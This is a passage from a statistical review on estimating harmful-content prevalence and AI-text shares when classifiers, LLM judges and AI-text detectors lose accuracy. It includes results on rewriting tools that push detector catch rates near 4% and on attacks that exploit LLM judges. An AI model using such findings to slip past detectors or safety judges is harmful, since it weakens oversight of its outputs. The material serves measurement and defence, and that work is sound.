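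Multiplying by precision can also lower the estimate too much when the judge has marked several responses to the same request as harmful. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance that at least one of five marked responses is harmful is about 71%. The researchers therefore advise collecting several positives per request instead of stopping at the first. Extra positives help less when the judge repeats the same mistake on a request.

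The researchers also checked whether responses became more harmful as an attack progressed. The share that people rated harmful stayed roughly flat. This is consistent with further optimization mostly exploiting the judge, but the researchers point out that how they selected responses may have produced the pattern. StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals, so an attack that works mainly by overcoming refusals would show little further change among the remaining responses.

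Optimization can't fully explain the judge's errors. Direct prompting involves no optimization, yet Llama's responses to it were among the hardest to judge. Models write differently, and that alone can change a judge's error rates.

### One judge, two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this effect on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using the answer key for gold labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. An LLM judge then saw each question and the model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The positive class is a correct answer.

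On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 57% of the incorrect ones, for a J of 0.18. It accepted 98% of Qwen's correct answers and 45% of the incorrect ones, for a J of 0.53. The error rates differed even though nobody had optimized either model against the judge.

Suppose an evaluator has gold labels for Qwen and wants to compare it with Gemma 3 without paying for more labels. The evaluator could use shared calibration, which applies the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models. The judge accepted 66.7% of Gemma 3's answers, so the adjusted count is (66.7 − 44.7)/52.8, or about 42%, whereas Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%.

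The table gives several estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Prediction-powered inference here uses labelled answers from both models, and the total number of labels is the same as for shared calibration.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw counts | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
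| Adjusted counts, shared calibration | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Adjusted counts, separate calibration | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the worse model already looked better in the raw counts. Shared calibration divides the raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.53, which nearly doubles the apparent gap without changing its sign. The resulting interval lies entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that the better model was worse. Separate calibration avoids that false confidence, but Gemma 3's J is so low that the interval is almost 100 points wide.

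The mathematics result is more worrying for anyone hoping to check the assumption of shared calibration first. The judge's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference in J easily included zero. Shared calibration still led to a confident conclusion that the models differed, though they were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a large gap in J as a reason to reject shared calibration, but doesn't consider a small gap enough to justify it.

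Simulations with a true difference of five points gave a similar result. Fiedler fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it step by step for the other. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the comparison with shared calibration was more biased than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The paper's formula for this bias has J in the denominator, so any mismatch between the models causes more bias when the judge is weak.

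The difference between two models' estimated accuracies can also be right when both estimates are far too high. On law questions, a different judge, Mistral Large, put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overrated both models by about 39 points, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

Some of what Fiedler counts as judge error may come from a mismatch between the judge's instructions and the gold label. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the gold label depended only on the final answer. If a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, a judge that correctly rejected the reasoning would be scored as having missed a positive. But the same mismatch could arise in a safety evaluation, and the adjusted count would be just as wrong whatever caused the difference in error rates.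 The case study also covers only two fairly small models.

### Counting AI-written text by its vocabulary

Estimates of AI-written text offer a longer record of changing error rates, with millions of documents and writers who know that readers are looking for signs of AI. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed an early method to estimate how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences came from language models. They treated the reviews as a mixture

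$$(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q$$

where P is the distribution of human-written text, Q is the distribution of AI-generated text and α is the share from AI. The method has four steps.

1. Collect reviews known to be human-written, and have a language model write reviews of papers from the same instructions.
2. For each adjective, record the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.
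3. Check the method on mixtures whose true α is known.
4. Find the α that makes the adjectives in the new reviews most probable.

With only one adjective, this method is equivalent to the adjusted count. Suppose the adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, so it acts as a classifier with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 11%. If it appears in 2% of the new sentences, the estimate of α is (2 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 10%. If writers then delete half of its appearances in AI text, it appears in 1.45% of all sentences, and the estimate falls to 4.5% although α is still 10%. Using many adjectives makes the estimate more precise, but the method still assumes label shift, meaning that P and Q stay fixed.

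Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews and 16.9% in EMNLP 2023 reviews. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

Even before writers adapt, Q is hard to estimate because it depends on which model people use and what they ask it to do. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) note in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that two groups applied mixture methods to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35% and 18%. The groups had used different prompts and models to produce their AI text.

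By then, some of the marker words were about to become less useful. Geng and Trotta had already found that "delve" was declining in abstracts up to the end of 2024. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) counted words in 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" and its variants appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23 over the same years.

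An estimate of AI use calibrated on "delve" in 2024 would now come out slightly below zero, while one calibrated on "underscore" would show AI use growing by more than half since 2024. Of 17 published marker words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at twice their earlier level in 2026. The 2024 rise was about as large in papers that never mention language models, so it did not come from researchers quoting AI output.

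The pattern extends beyond one conference. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some of these terms became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. As with the earlier decline of "delve", writers or newer models could be responsible. The cause matters for predicting the next change because writers may react to a published list of words, while a model's vocabulary may shift without one.

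Adaptation can also distort comparisons between groups. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) raised the possibility that native English speakers use language models as much as other researchers but are better at noticing and removing unnatural words. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that AI was used in 37% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from the rest of the world. Some of that gap could come from a difference in TPR between the two groups.

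### An estimate that assumes a perfect TPR

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid having to estimate Q. They start from 379 words that became unusually common in biomedical abstracts in 2024, and record the share of papers that contain at least one word from a chosen set. They then extrapolate the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict what that share would have been without language models. If q is the observed share and h the predicted one, the proportion of papers with AI help is at least

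$$\frac{q-h}{1-h}$$

This is the adjusted count with h as the FPR and a TPR of 1. In December 2025, half of abstracts contained "these", compared with a predicted 33%, which gives a lower bound of 25%. Almost every model-edited paper contains at least one word from a larger set, so using a larger set brings the TPR closer to 1 and the bound closer to the true share. For full papers, the estimate was 89%.

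A writer who deletes "delve" but leaves dozens of other markers makes little difference to this estimate. If writers remove all the markers, the estimate becomes too low. False positives could make it too high, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to use its vocabulary themselves, and the method would count their papers as AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct AI editing. They also cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used language models for writing help, compared with their own estimate of 77% for all of 2025.

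The 89% is the share of papers with some sign of AI help anywhere in the text. For random 255-word passages, the December 2025 estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. A figure for whole papers therefore can't be compared directly with one for sentences, such as the estimates for peer reviews.

### Detectors outside their benchmarks

Commercial and open detectors label individual texts, while word-frequency methods estimate the share of AI text in a collection. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, compared the two approaches on arXiv papers. They first tested both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when AI-written papers should have been very rare. The detector, Pangram, flagged none. The word-frequency method put AI text at 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of review papers, perhaps because reviews have always used more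 of the marker words.

They used these figures to apply a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each kind of paper. After the correction, the word-frequency method estimated that AI-written papers made up 12.9% of computer science reviews in 2023 and 28.2% in 2025. Pangram's figures were 7.4% and 43.3%. The share roughly doubled by the first method and grew almost sixfold by the second. A falling TPR for the marker words would produce this gap, but so would a detector that recognizes newer models more easily than older ones. The early papers can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they test only the FPR.

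A low FPR on one kind of text may not carry over to another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open version of Pangram to an FPR of 1% on benchmark texts, then ran it on web pages saved before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Almost none of those bilingual pages can have been AI-written, but an analyst using the benchmark FPR and a TPR of 72.5% would have got an adjusted count of 38% for them.

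To check whether these were false alarms, the researchers ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. The open detector's errors also clustered within websites, which suggests it was reacting to page templates. Because the old pages came from the same web archive as the new ones, Visokay and colleagues could estimate the FPR separately by language, page length and type of site. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

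Old text is much less useful for measuring the TPR. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirmed low FPRs for two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, but could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Researchers therefore have to generate AI text themselves or use an existing benchmark, and the TPR they measure depends heavily on the text they choose.

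In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had a language model polish published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. They ran two commercial detectors on the results, put all the texts through an automated rewriting tool, and ran the detectors again. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) compared simpler detectors on text from two families of models. The table shows how the TPR changed in each case. For the commercial detectors, it uses the abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

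| Detector | Texts compared | TPR on the first | TPR on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | Written by Llama; written by Mistral | 61.1% | 11.5% |
| Binoculars | Written by Llama; written by Mistral | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Pangram | New abstracts; polished abstracts | 97.3% | 80.1% |
| GPTZero | New abstracts; polished abstracts | 85.1% | 48.5% |
| Pangram | Before rewriting; after rewriting | 86.5% | 3.4% |
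| GPTZero | Before rewriting; after rewriting | 61.6% | 3.9% |

Only the last two rows involve a tool meant to defeat detection. If everyone who used AI also used such a tool, an adjusted count based on Pangram's earlier TPR would equal about 4% of the true number of AI-written texts. Karr and colleagues tested one rewriting tool on every text, so their result shows how far the TPR can fall. In a real population, the TPR would lie between the two columns, depending on how many writers use these tools. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and fewer people will use a rewriting tool if it damages the text.

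The changes in the other rows can happen without such intent. A detector's TPR on a real population can fall because people switch to another model, or because they start using AI to polish their own drafts instead of having it write from scratch. The likelihood score is very sensitive to the choice between these two models and Binoculars is not, so averaging over a benchmark can hide a weakness that matters for a particular population. Binoculars has weaknesses too. Geng and Trotta ran it on real abstracts from 2018 to 2025 and found no change in the average score, although word frequencies had changed markedly. It also scored abstracts that a model had fully revised much like the originals.

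Karr and colleagues also found no false positives among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but the detectors flagged 9 to 15% of unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those abstracts were probably written with AI, so this figure includes true positives as well as any new false positives. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of those in theology. Without gold labels, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from AI use and how much from the way theologians write.

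The web estimate is subject to the same uncertainty. Across the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, the open detector's TPR ranged from 66% to 100% for English text and was only 36% for other languages. With no false positives, lowering the assumed TPR from 100% to 66% would raise an adjusted count by half. Their model lets the rates vary, yet its 95% interval is only 22.9 to 24.4%. That interval depends partly on the assumption that their two detectors make independent errors. The assumption held almost exactly on human-written pages, but the detectors tended to miss the same AI-written benchmark texts, which the researchers say biases the estimate downwards.

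## Can unlabelled data reveal evasion or bound its effect?

A platform has far more unlabelled posts than its reviewers can read, and those posts alone can reveal some kinds of evasion. As proved earlier, they can't reveal violating posts that look exactly like ordinary harmless ones. For those, an analyst can only work out which prevalences are possible, given some limit on how high the classifier's error rates have become.

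### Testing the fit of the old scores

If the scores within each class have not changed since calibration, the new scores must be a mixture of the old positive scores and the old negative ones. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) propose a test of this in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*. The analyst finds the mixture closest to the new scores and measures the gap between them, for instance as the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the analyst repeats the calculation on many simulated data sets in which the assumption is true. If hardly any simulated gap is as large as the real one, the scores within at least one class have probably changed. The tests that Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues proposed instead assume label shift and check whether prevalence has changed.

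The earlier score-matching example shows what the test can and can't detect. On the calibration set, 10% of positives had low scores, 30% had medium scores and 60% had high scores. For negatives, the shares were 80%, 15% and 5%. True prevalence is 10% in every row below.

| What has happened since calibration | Low | Medium | High | Closest mixture of the old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 16.5% | 10.5% | Exact fit at 10% positive |
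| Half of the violating posts are a new kind that always scores medium | 72.5% | 20.0% | 7.5% | No exact fit; closest at 8% |
| Half of the violating posts look like ordinary harmless ones | 76.5% | 15.75% | 7.75% | Exact fit at 5% positive |

In the second row, the best mixture still misses by 1.9 percentage points. A few thousand new posts would normally be enough to detect that gap if the calibration set is large. In the third row, the fit is perfect, so the test will raise an alarm no more often than when nothing has changed, even though the estimate will be half the true prevalence.

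Vaz and colleagues describe the reverse of this blind spot. In one simulation, 60% of the new items were positive, and the researchers gradually shifted the scores of the new negatives. The test usually detected the shift, but not when the new negatives had the same scores as positives, because the data then fitted a mixture of 100% positives.

New kinds of harmful content are harder to detect when the harm is rare. If prevalence in the second row were 1%, the new kind would make up 0.5% of posts, and detecting it would take about a hundred times as many posts. The calibration set would also have to be larger. With 10,000 gold-labelled harmless posts, the standard error of the share that score medium is about 0.36 percentage points, which could easily hide a change of this size.

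Larger mismatches occur in real data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports how three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2) classified responses by toxicity. On 1,000 responses that experts had also labelled, the models unanimously marked 26.2% of the toxic responses and 4.3% of the others as toxic. In any mixture of those two groups, they would therefore unanimously mark at most 26.2% as toxic. In a second set of 28,194 responses, they unanimously marked 44.4% as toxic. An adjusted count based on the average number of positive votes would put the prevalence of toxicity in that set at about 103%.

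So the old error rates don't apply to the second set, but the votes can't show why. The models may have caught more of the toxic responses, or wrongly marked more of the harmless ones. A failed test is a reason to collect new gold labels, but it doesn't by itself show whether the old estimate is too high or too low.

### Allowing for an unknown component

Instead of rejecting the old distributions when they don't fit, an analyst can assume that a small part of the data comes from somewhere else. Statisticians call this contamination. With N for the old distribution of harmless posts and G for that of violating ones, the new posts have the distribution

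$$(1-\lambda)\,[(1-\beta)N+\beta G]+\lambda H$$

where λ is the contaminated share, H is an unknown distribution and β is the share of violating posts in the rest of the data.

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves that maximum likelihood, which EM computes, tolerates a little contamination of any kind. If the analyst knows the old class distributions, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ)

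$$C\,\lVert\hat\beta-\beta\rVert_1^2\le\lambda+\frac{k\log(n/k)+\xi}{n}$$

Here k is the number of classes, n is the number of new items, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute errors in the class shares. C is a constant that depends on how different the classes are.

More data shrinks the last term but not λ. Because the bound applies to the squared error, even a small λ allows a large error. If λ is 0.5% and C is 1, the bound allows an error of about 3.5 percentage points in the share of violating posts. That might be acceptable when prevalence is near 50%, but the bound is useless for a harm that affects 1% of posts.

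Even a perfect estimate of β can also leave out the posts that the analyst most wants to find. Suppose 1% of posts break a rule and half of those look like harmless posts. If the disguised posts are the contamination, then λ is 0.5% and β is also about 0.5%, which is only half the true prevalence. Ignoring the unknown component makes sense when it consists of corrupted files, but not when it consists of harmful posts. An analyst who knew that λ was at most 0.5% could conclude that prevalence was between about 0.5% and 1%. But that limit has to come from outside the data, because the disguised posts can't be distinguished from harmless ones within it.

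Lecestre leaves "the stronger adversarial contamination setting" for future work. In robust statistics, adversarial contamination usually means that an opponent sees the data before choosing which items to corrupt. This is closer to what happens on a platform, where writers can respond to what the classifier removes.

The labelled data can also be contaminated. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers an analyst with many calibration sets, some of which violate the label shift assumption. The method gives no weight to sets whose results stand out from the rest, and the analyst has to supply an upper limit on the share of bad sets. This could protect a platform from a badly trained team of reviewers in one country. It doesn't help if writers have changed their posts since calibration, because all the old sets are then out of date together.

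### Letting some features change

Other models relax label shift by naming the features that may change. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, divide an item's features into two groups, z and x. The relation between z and the label may change, but x must keep the same distribution among items with the same label and the same z:

$$Q(x\mid y,z)=P(x\mid y,z)$$

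Their example is a disease whose prevalence rises from 40% to 50% among people over 40 and falls from 20% to 10% among younger people. If the two groups are equally large, overall prevalence stays at 30%. The label shift assumption fails because people with the disease are now older on average, and older patients may have different symptoms. The weaker assumption still holds if the disease causes the same symptoms as before in each age group.

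The same idea solves the earlier problem in which a war brings more news reports to a platform and prevalence seems to rise when it hasn't. If z records whether a post is a news report, the analyst can correct each group with its own error rates and recover the true prevalence. For more complicated features, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk fit a regression model by EM. Their experiments, on artificial data and hospital records, measure how accurately the method classifies individual cases, so they provide little direct evidence about how well it estimates prevalence.

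Evasion breaks this assumption if writers change violating posts within a group, for example by rewording posts that are not news. The analyst could move wording into z, but that leaves fewer features that are assumed to be stable. If z contained everything about a post, the analyst would have no features left from which to infer the new prevalence.

Generalized label shift, which Xu and colleagues also describe, requires label shift to hold for some transformation of the content, but not necessarily for the content itself. The assumption that Vaz and colleagues test is the special case in which the transformation is the classifier's score. For fraudulent advertisements, an analyst might ignore the wording and keep only the account that receives the money. Estimates based on that account would remain valid if writers reworded the advertisements, but not if they changed the account. Choosing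 a stable transformation therefore requires knowing what writers can't easily change. A fit test on the transformed data has the same blind spot as before.

### Bounds from a range of error rates

An analyst who doesn't know the current error rates may still be able to put an upper limit on them. Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst makes assumptions weak enough to be believable and reports every answer consistent with them, usually a range.

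Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used it early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested and the tests missed some infections. They assumed that every positive result was correct, that 10 to 40% of negative results were wrong, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. By 6 April 2020, New York State had tested 1.7% of its population, and 40.8% of those tests were positive. At most 40% of the other 59.2% were infected too, so the infection rate among tested people was at most 64.5%. Because untested people were assumed to be no more likely to be infected, 64.5% is also the upper bound for the whole population. The lower bound is 0.8%, which would be the rate if no untested people were infected and only 10% of negative results were wrong.

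The range from 0.8% to 64.5% is very wide, but without the third assumption it would have spanned more than 98 percentage points. Even wide bounds can rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by that date, while the bounds implied a death rate of at most 8.6% among all infected people.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier. For a raw count q between the FPR and the TPR, the adjusted count rises when either error rate falls. The highest possible rates therefore give the lowest prevalence p, and the lowest possible rates give the highest:

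$$\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}_{\max}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\max}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\max}}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}_{\min}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\min}-\mathrm{FPR}_{\min}}$$

In the running example, evasion has halved the TPR and the raw count is 2.43%. Suppose the analyst believes that the TPR is between 0.45 and 0.90 and the FPR between 0.018 and 0.022. The lower bound on prevalence is then 0.0023/0.878, or about 0.26%, and the upper bound is 0.0063/0.432, or about 1.46%. This range contains the true prevalence, 1%. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink as the classifier labels more posts.

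The narrow range for the FPR contributes as much to the width of the bounds as the wide range for the TPR. The bounds would be 0.49% and 1.00% if the analyst knew that the FPR was exactly 0.02, and 0.54% and 1.46% if the analyst instead knew that the TPR was exactly 0.45.

The upper bound depends heavily on the lowest TPR the analyst considers possible. The table keeps the raw count at 2.43% and the lowest FPR at 0.018.

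| Lowest possible TPR | Highest possible prevalence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 45% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 3% | 53% |
| 2.43% or less | 100% |

The last row follows from the definition of the TPR. If every post broke the rule and the classifier flagged 2.43% of them, the raw count would be 2.43%. An analyst who can't rule out a TPR that low therefore can't rule out any prevalence between the lower bound and 100%. The lower bound is zero if the FPR could be as high as the raw count.

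A minimum FPR may also be hard to justify, because the FPR falls when writers of harmless posts adapt to the classifier. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer don't use one. They divide the raw count by the lowest possible TPR to get their upper bound. In this example, that bound is 5.4% instead of 1.46%.

Knowing how the two error rates are related can narrow the bounds on prevalence. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) studies medical tests that researchers have checked only against another imperfect test. In that situation, the data limit which pairs of error rates are possible, and ignoring this limit makes the bounds wider than necessary. The same situation arises in moderation when the gold labels are imperfect.

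### Would more judges help?

Researchers have long estimated raters' error rates without gold labels by studying how often the raters disagree. The usual method assumes that, among items with the same true label, raters make mistakes independently. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer reject this assumption for language models, which share training data and may be wrong about the same items. They prove that without some limit on the errors, the labels of any number of models, under any number of prompts, are consistent with every prevalence from 0 to 100%. This is because the models might produce the same pattern of labels for positive and negative items. A 95% confidence interval valid in all such cases would have to run from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of samples.

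Bounds require a minimum accuracy, which normally comes from gold labels. Assuming only that positive items get at least as many positive votes as negative items do is not enough, because the two could still be equal. On the 1,000 expert-labelled responses, GPT-4 marked 56.2% as toxic. Using cautious minimums for its accuracy, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer bound the prevalence between 46.8% and 74.4%, and the true figure was 65%. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models, and the other two did not narrow this range.

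Recording which model gave which label narrows the range. If the researchers had kept only the number of positive votes for each response, the range would have been 30.8% to 78.8%. For the 28,194 other responses, they had only vote counts, and the bounds were 55.4% and 100%. Even to get those bounds, they had to assume that the models' average accuracy was no lower than on the first set, and the mismatch in the votes gives some reason to doubt that.

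Graded scores can narrow the bounds further. For each candidate prevalence, the analyst assumes the highest-scoring items are the positives. If even their average score is below the assumed minimum for positives, the analyst can rule out that prevalence. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 65%, using the whole distribution of scores instead of only its average narrowed the range from 38–81% to 48–78%. If this rules out every prevalence, the assumed minimums must be wrong for the new data. This is another test for changed error rates, although it too can miss disguised positives.

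### Constrained maximum likelihood

Limits on the error rates can also make a single estimate less noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of responses that both people and an LLM judge have labelled with a large set that only the judge has labelled. The method chooses the prevalence, TPR and FPR that together make all the labels most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within 75% credible intervals. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the rate, given the human labels and a uniform starting belief.

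They estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and, in another experiment, the error rate of a small language model that classified toxic comments. The constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% in each experiment. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence, with separate ranges for each group, lowered it by up to about 30% on the unsafe responses and 23% on the comments. A 30% drop in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The largest gains came when there were few human labels.

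The ranges that produce these gains can also bias the estimate if they are wrong. Shen and colleagues show that, in the simple case where the analyst fixes each error rate at one value, a mistake in either value causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. When failures are rare, a mistake in the FPR biases the estimate much more than a mistake of the same size in the TPR, as it does for the adjusted count.

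The experiments don't test what happens when content adapts, because the human labels came from the same model's responses as the judge-only labels. Ranges from an older calibration set would reflect only the uncertainty in measuring the old rates, so they wouldn't account for how far those rates could have moved. Suppose the classifier in the running example caught 900 of 1,000 violating posts at calibration. The 75% credible interval for its TPR would be about 89% to 91%, but its TPR after evasion is 45%.

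### Where would a credible range come from?

Ranges based on past changes in error rates would be very wide. The rewriting tool that Karr and colleagues tested cut one detector's TPR to 3.4%. If the moderation classifier's TPR could fall that low, the upper bound in the running example would be about 39%. Perhaps few writers use such a tool, but the analyst would need evidence of how few.

A platform could also pay testers to disguise violating posts and measure how many the classifier still catches. This would show that the TPR can fall at least that far for determined writers. It would not establish a minimum TPR, because real writers may find methods that the testers missed. Estimates of how difficult evasion is for the writer, which the game-theoretic models use, have a similar weakness, since the platform rarely observes that difficulty.

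The analyst should fix the range before seeing the raw count, whatever the range is based on. Otherwise, a company could choose a lowest possible TPR that keeps the upper bound low. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give the same advice for choosing among the calibrated rules in their method.

Manski and Molinari concluded that collecting better data would be a more satisfactory way to narrow their bounds than making stronger assumptions, and that random testing "would contribute enormously". In the running example, if reviewers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts and found ten violations, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval is about as wide as the range from 0.26% to 1.46%, and it requires no assumption about the classifier.

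## How should items be sampled and labelled?

A random sample can give a valid estimate even while writers are evading the classifier, because the analyst randomly selects the posts that reviewers read. But the collection has to be fixed before the sample is drawn, so that nobody can change a post after learning that reviewers will check it. Every post must also have a known, non-zero chance of selection (a probability sample), and reviewers have to label the selected posts correctly. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be valid if a company can hide or alter the selected posts.

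The classifier can still help identify posts to sample more heavily or reduce the noise in the estimate. Its mistakes cannot bias the result in either role.

In the earlier example of a developer who discards every draft that a classifier marks, 100 of the 8,650 remaining responses are harmful, but the classifier's count is zero. If reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 of these responses, they will find about 12 harmful ones, for an estimate of about 1.2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points.

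### Weighting by the chance of selection

Harmful posts are rare, so analysts often sample high-scoring posts more heavily than others. The inverse-probability estimator corrects for this:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here N is the number of posts in the collection, S is the labelled sample, π is a post's chance of selection, and Y is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if not. A violating post adds 1/π to the sum with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average, whatever its score. If a writer lowers a post's score, reviewers are less likely to see it, but it counts for more if they do.

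In the running example, 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule and the classifier marks 900 of them, along with 1,980 harmless posts. Suppose the analyst gives each marked post a 50% chance of selection and each unmarked post a 1% chance. Reviewers then label about 2,400 posts. In the prevalence estimate, each violation they find counts as 2 posts if the classifier marked it and as 100 if it did not.

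| | Violations, marked and unmarked | Expected number in the sample | Weighted total | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 900 and 100 | 450 and 1 | 900 + 100 = 1,000 | 0.10 |
| After evasion halves the TPR | 450 and 550 | 225 and 5.5 | 450 + 550 = 1,000 | 0.23 |

The estimate is right on average in both rows, but evasion more than doubles its standard error. A plain random sample of the same size would have a standard error of about 0.20 points in the first row and 0.21 in the second. Sampling by score was therefore much more precise than random sampling before the evasion and slightly less precise after it.

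### Prediction-powered inference

A classifier can also contribute after the sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's predictions for every item and correct them with the average error on a random gold-labelled sample:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-f(X_j)\bigr)$$

If f is 1 for posts the classifier marks and 0 for the rest, the first term is the raw count. The second term is an unbiased estimate of the correction the raw count needs, because the n labelled posts are a random sample of the posts being counted. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

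In the running example, the raw count is 2.88% and the average correction is −1.88 points, which gives an estimate of 1%. After evasion halves the TPR, the raw count falls to 2.43% and the average correction becomes −1.43 points. The estimate stays at 1% only because the correction is calculated from fresh labels. An analyst who applied the old correction to the new raw count would get 0.55%.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original formula can be noisier than gold labels alone when the predictions are inaccurate. For rare harms, a classifier can be inaccurate enough to cause this even if it labels 98% of posts correctly. In the running example, 10,000 random gold labels alone give a 95% interval of ±0.20 points. Adding unlimited machine labels with the original formula widens the interval to ±0.28 points, because false positives outnumber violations by about two to one and correcting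 for them adds more noise than the classifier removes.

The remedy in *PPI++* is to multiply the predictions by a number λ. For a prevalence, Chen and colleagues write the tuned estimate as

$$\hat p_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

where the bars stand for averages. If the labelled sample happens to contain too few marked posts, it probably contains too few violations as well, and the second term makes up for part of the shortfall. Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ that the analyst chooses without looking at the gold labels in the sample. In practice analysts usually estimate the best λ from those labels, which adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

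| State of the classifier | Best λ | 95% interval with 10,000 gold labels, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TPR of 0.90 | 0.31 | ± 0.17 |
| TPR of 0.45 | 0.18 | ± 0.19 |
| Useless (TPR equals FPR) | 0 | ± 0.20 |

Evasion can remove the precision the classifier added, but a well-tuned estimate is never much worse than one based on the gold labels alone.

### What a clean sample can rule out

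Suppose reviewers label 500 randomly chosen low-scoring posts and find no violations. If a share p of low-scoring posts break the rule, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%. When reviewers find no violations, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels.

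| Low-scoring posts labelled, with no violations found | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |

These limits matter because almost all posts on a platform usually score low. If 97% of posts score low and 0.6% of those are violations, the missed violations would make up 0.58% of all posts. For comparison, Meta estimates that adult nudity accounts for at most 0.08% of views on Facebook.

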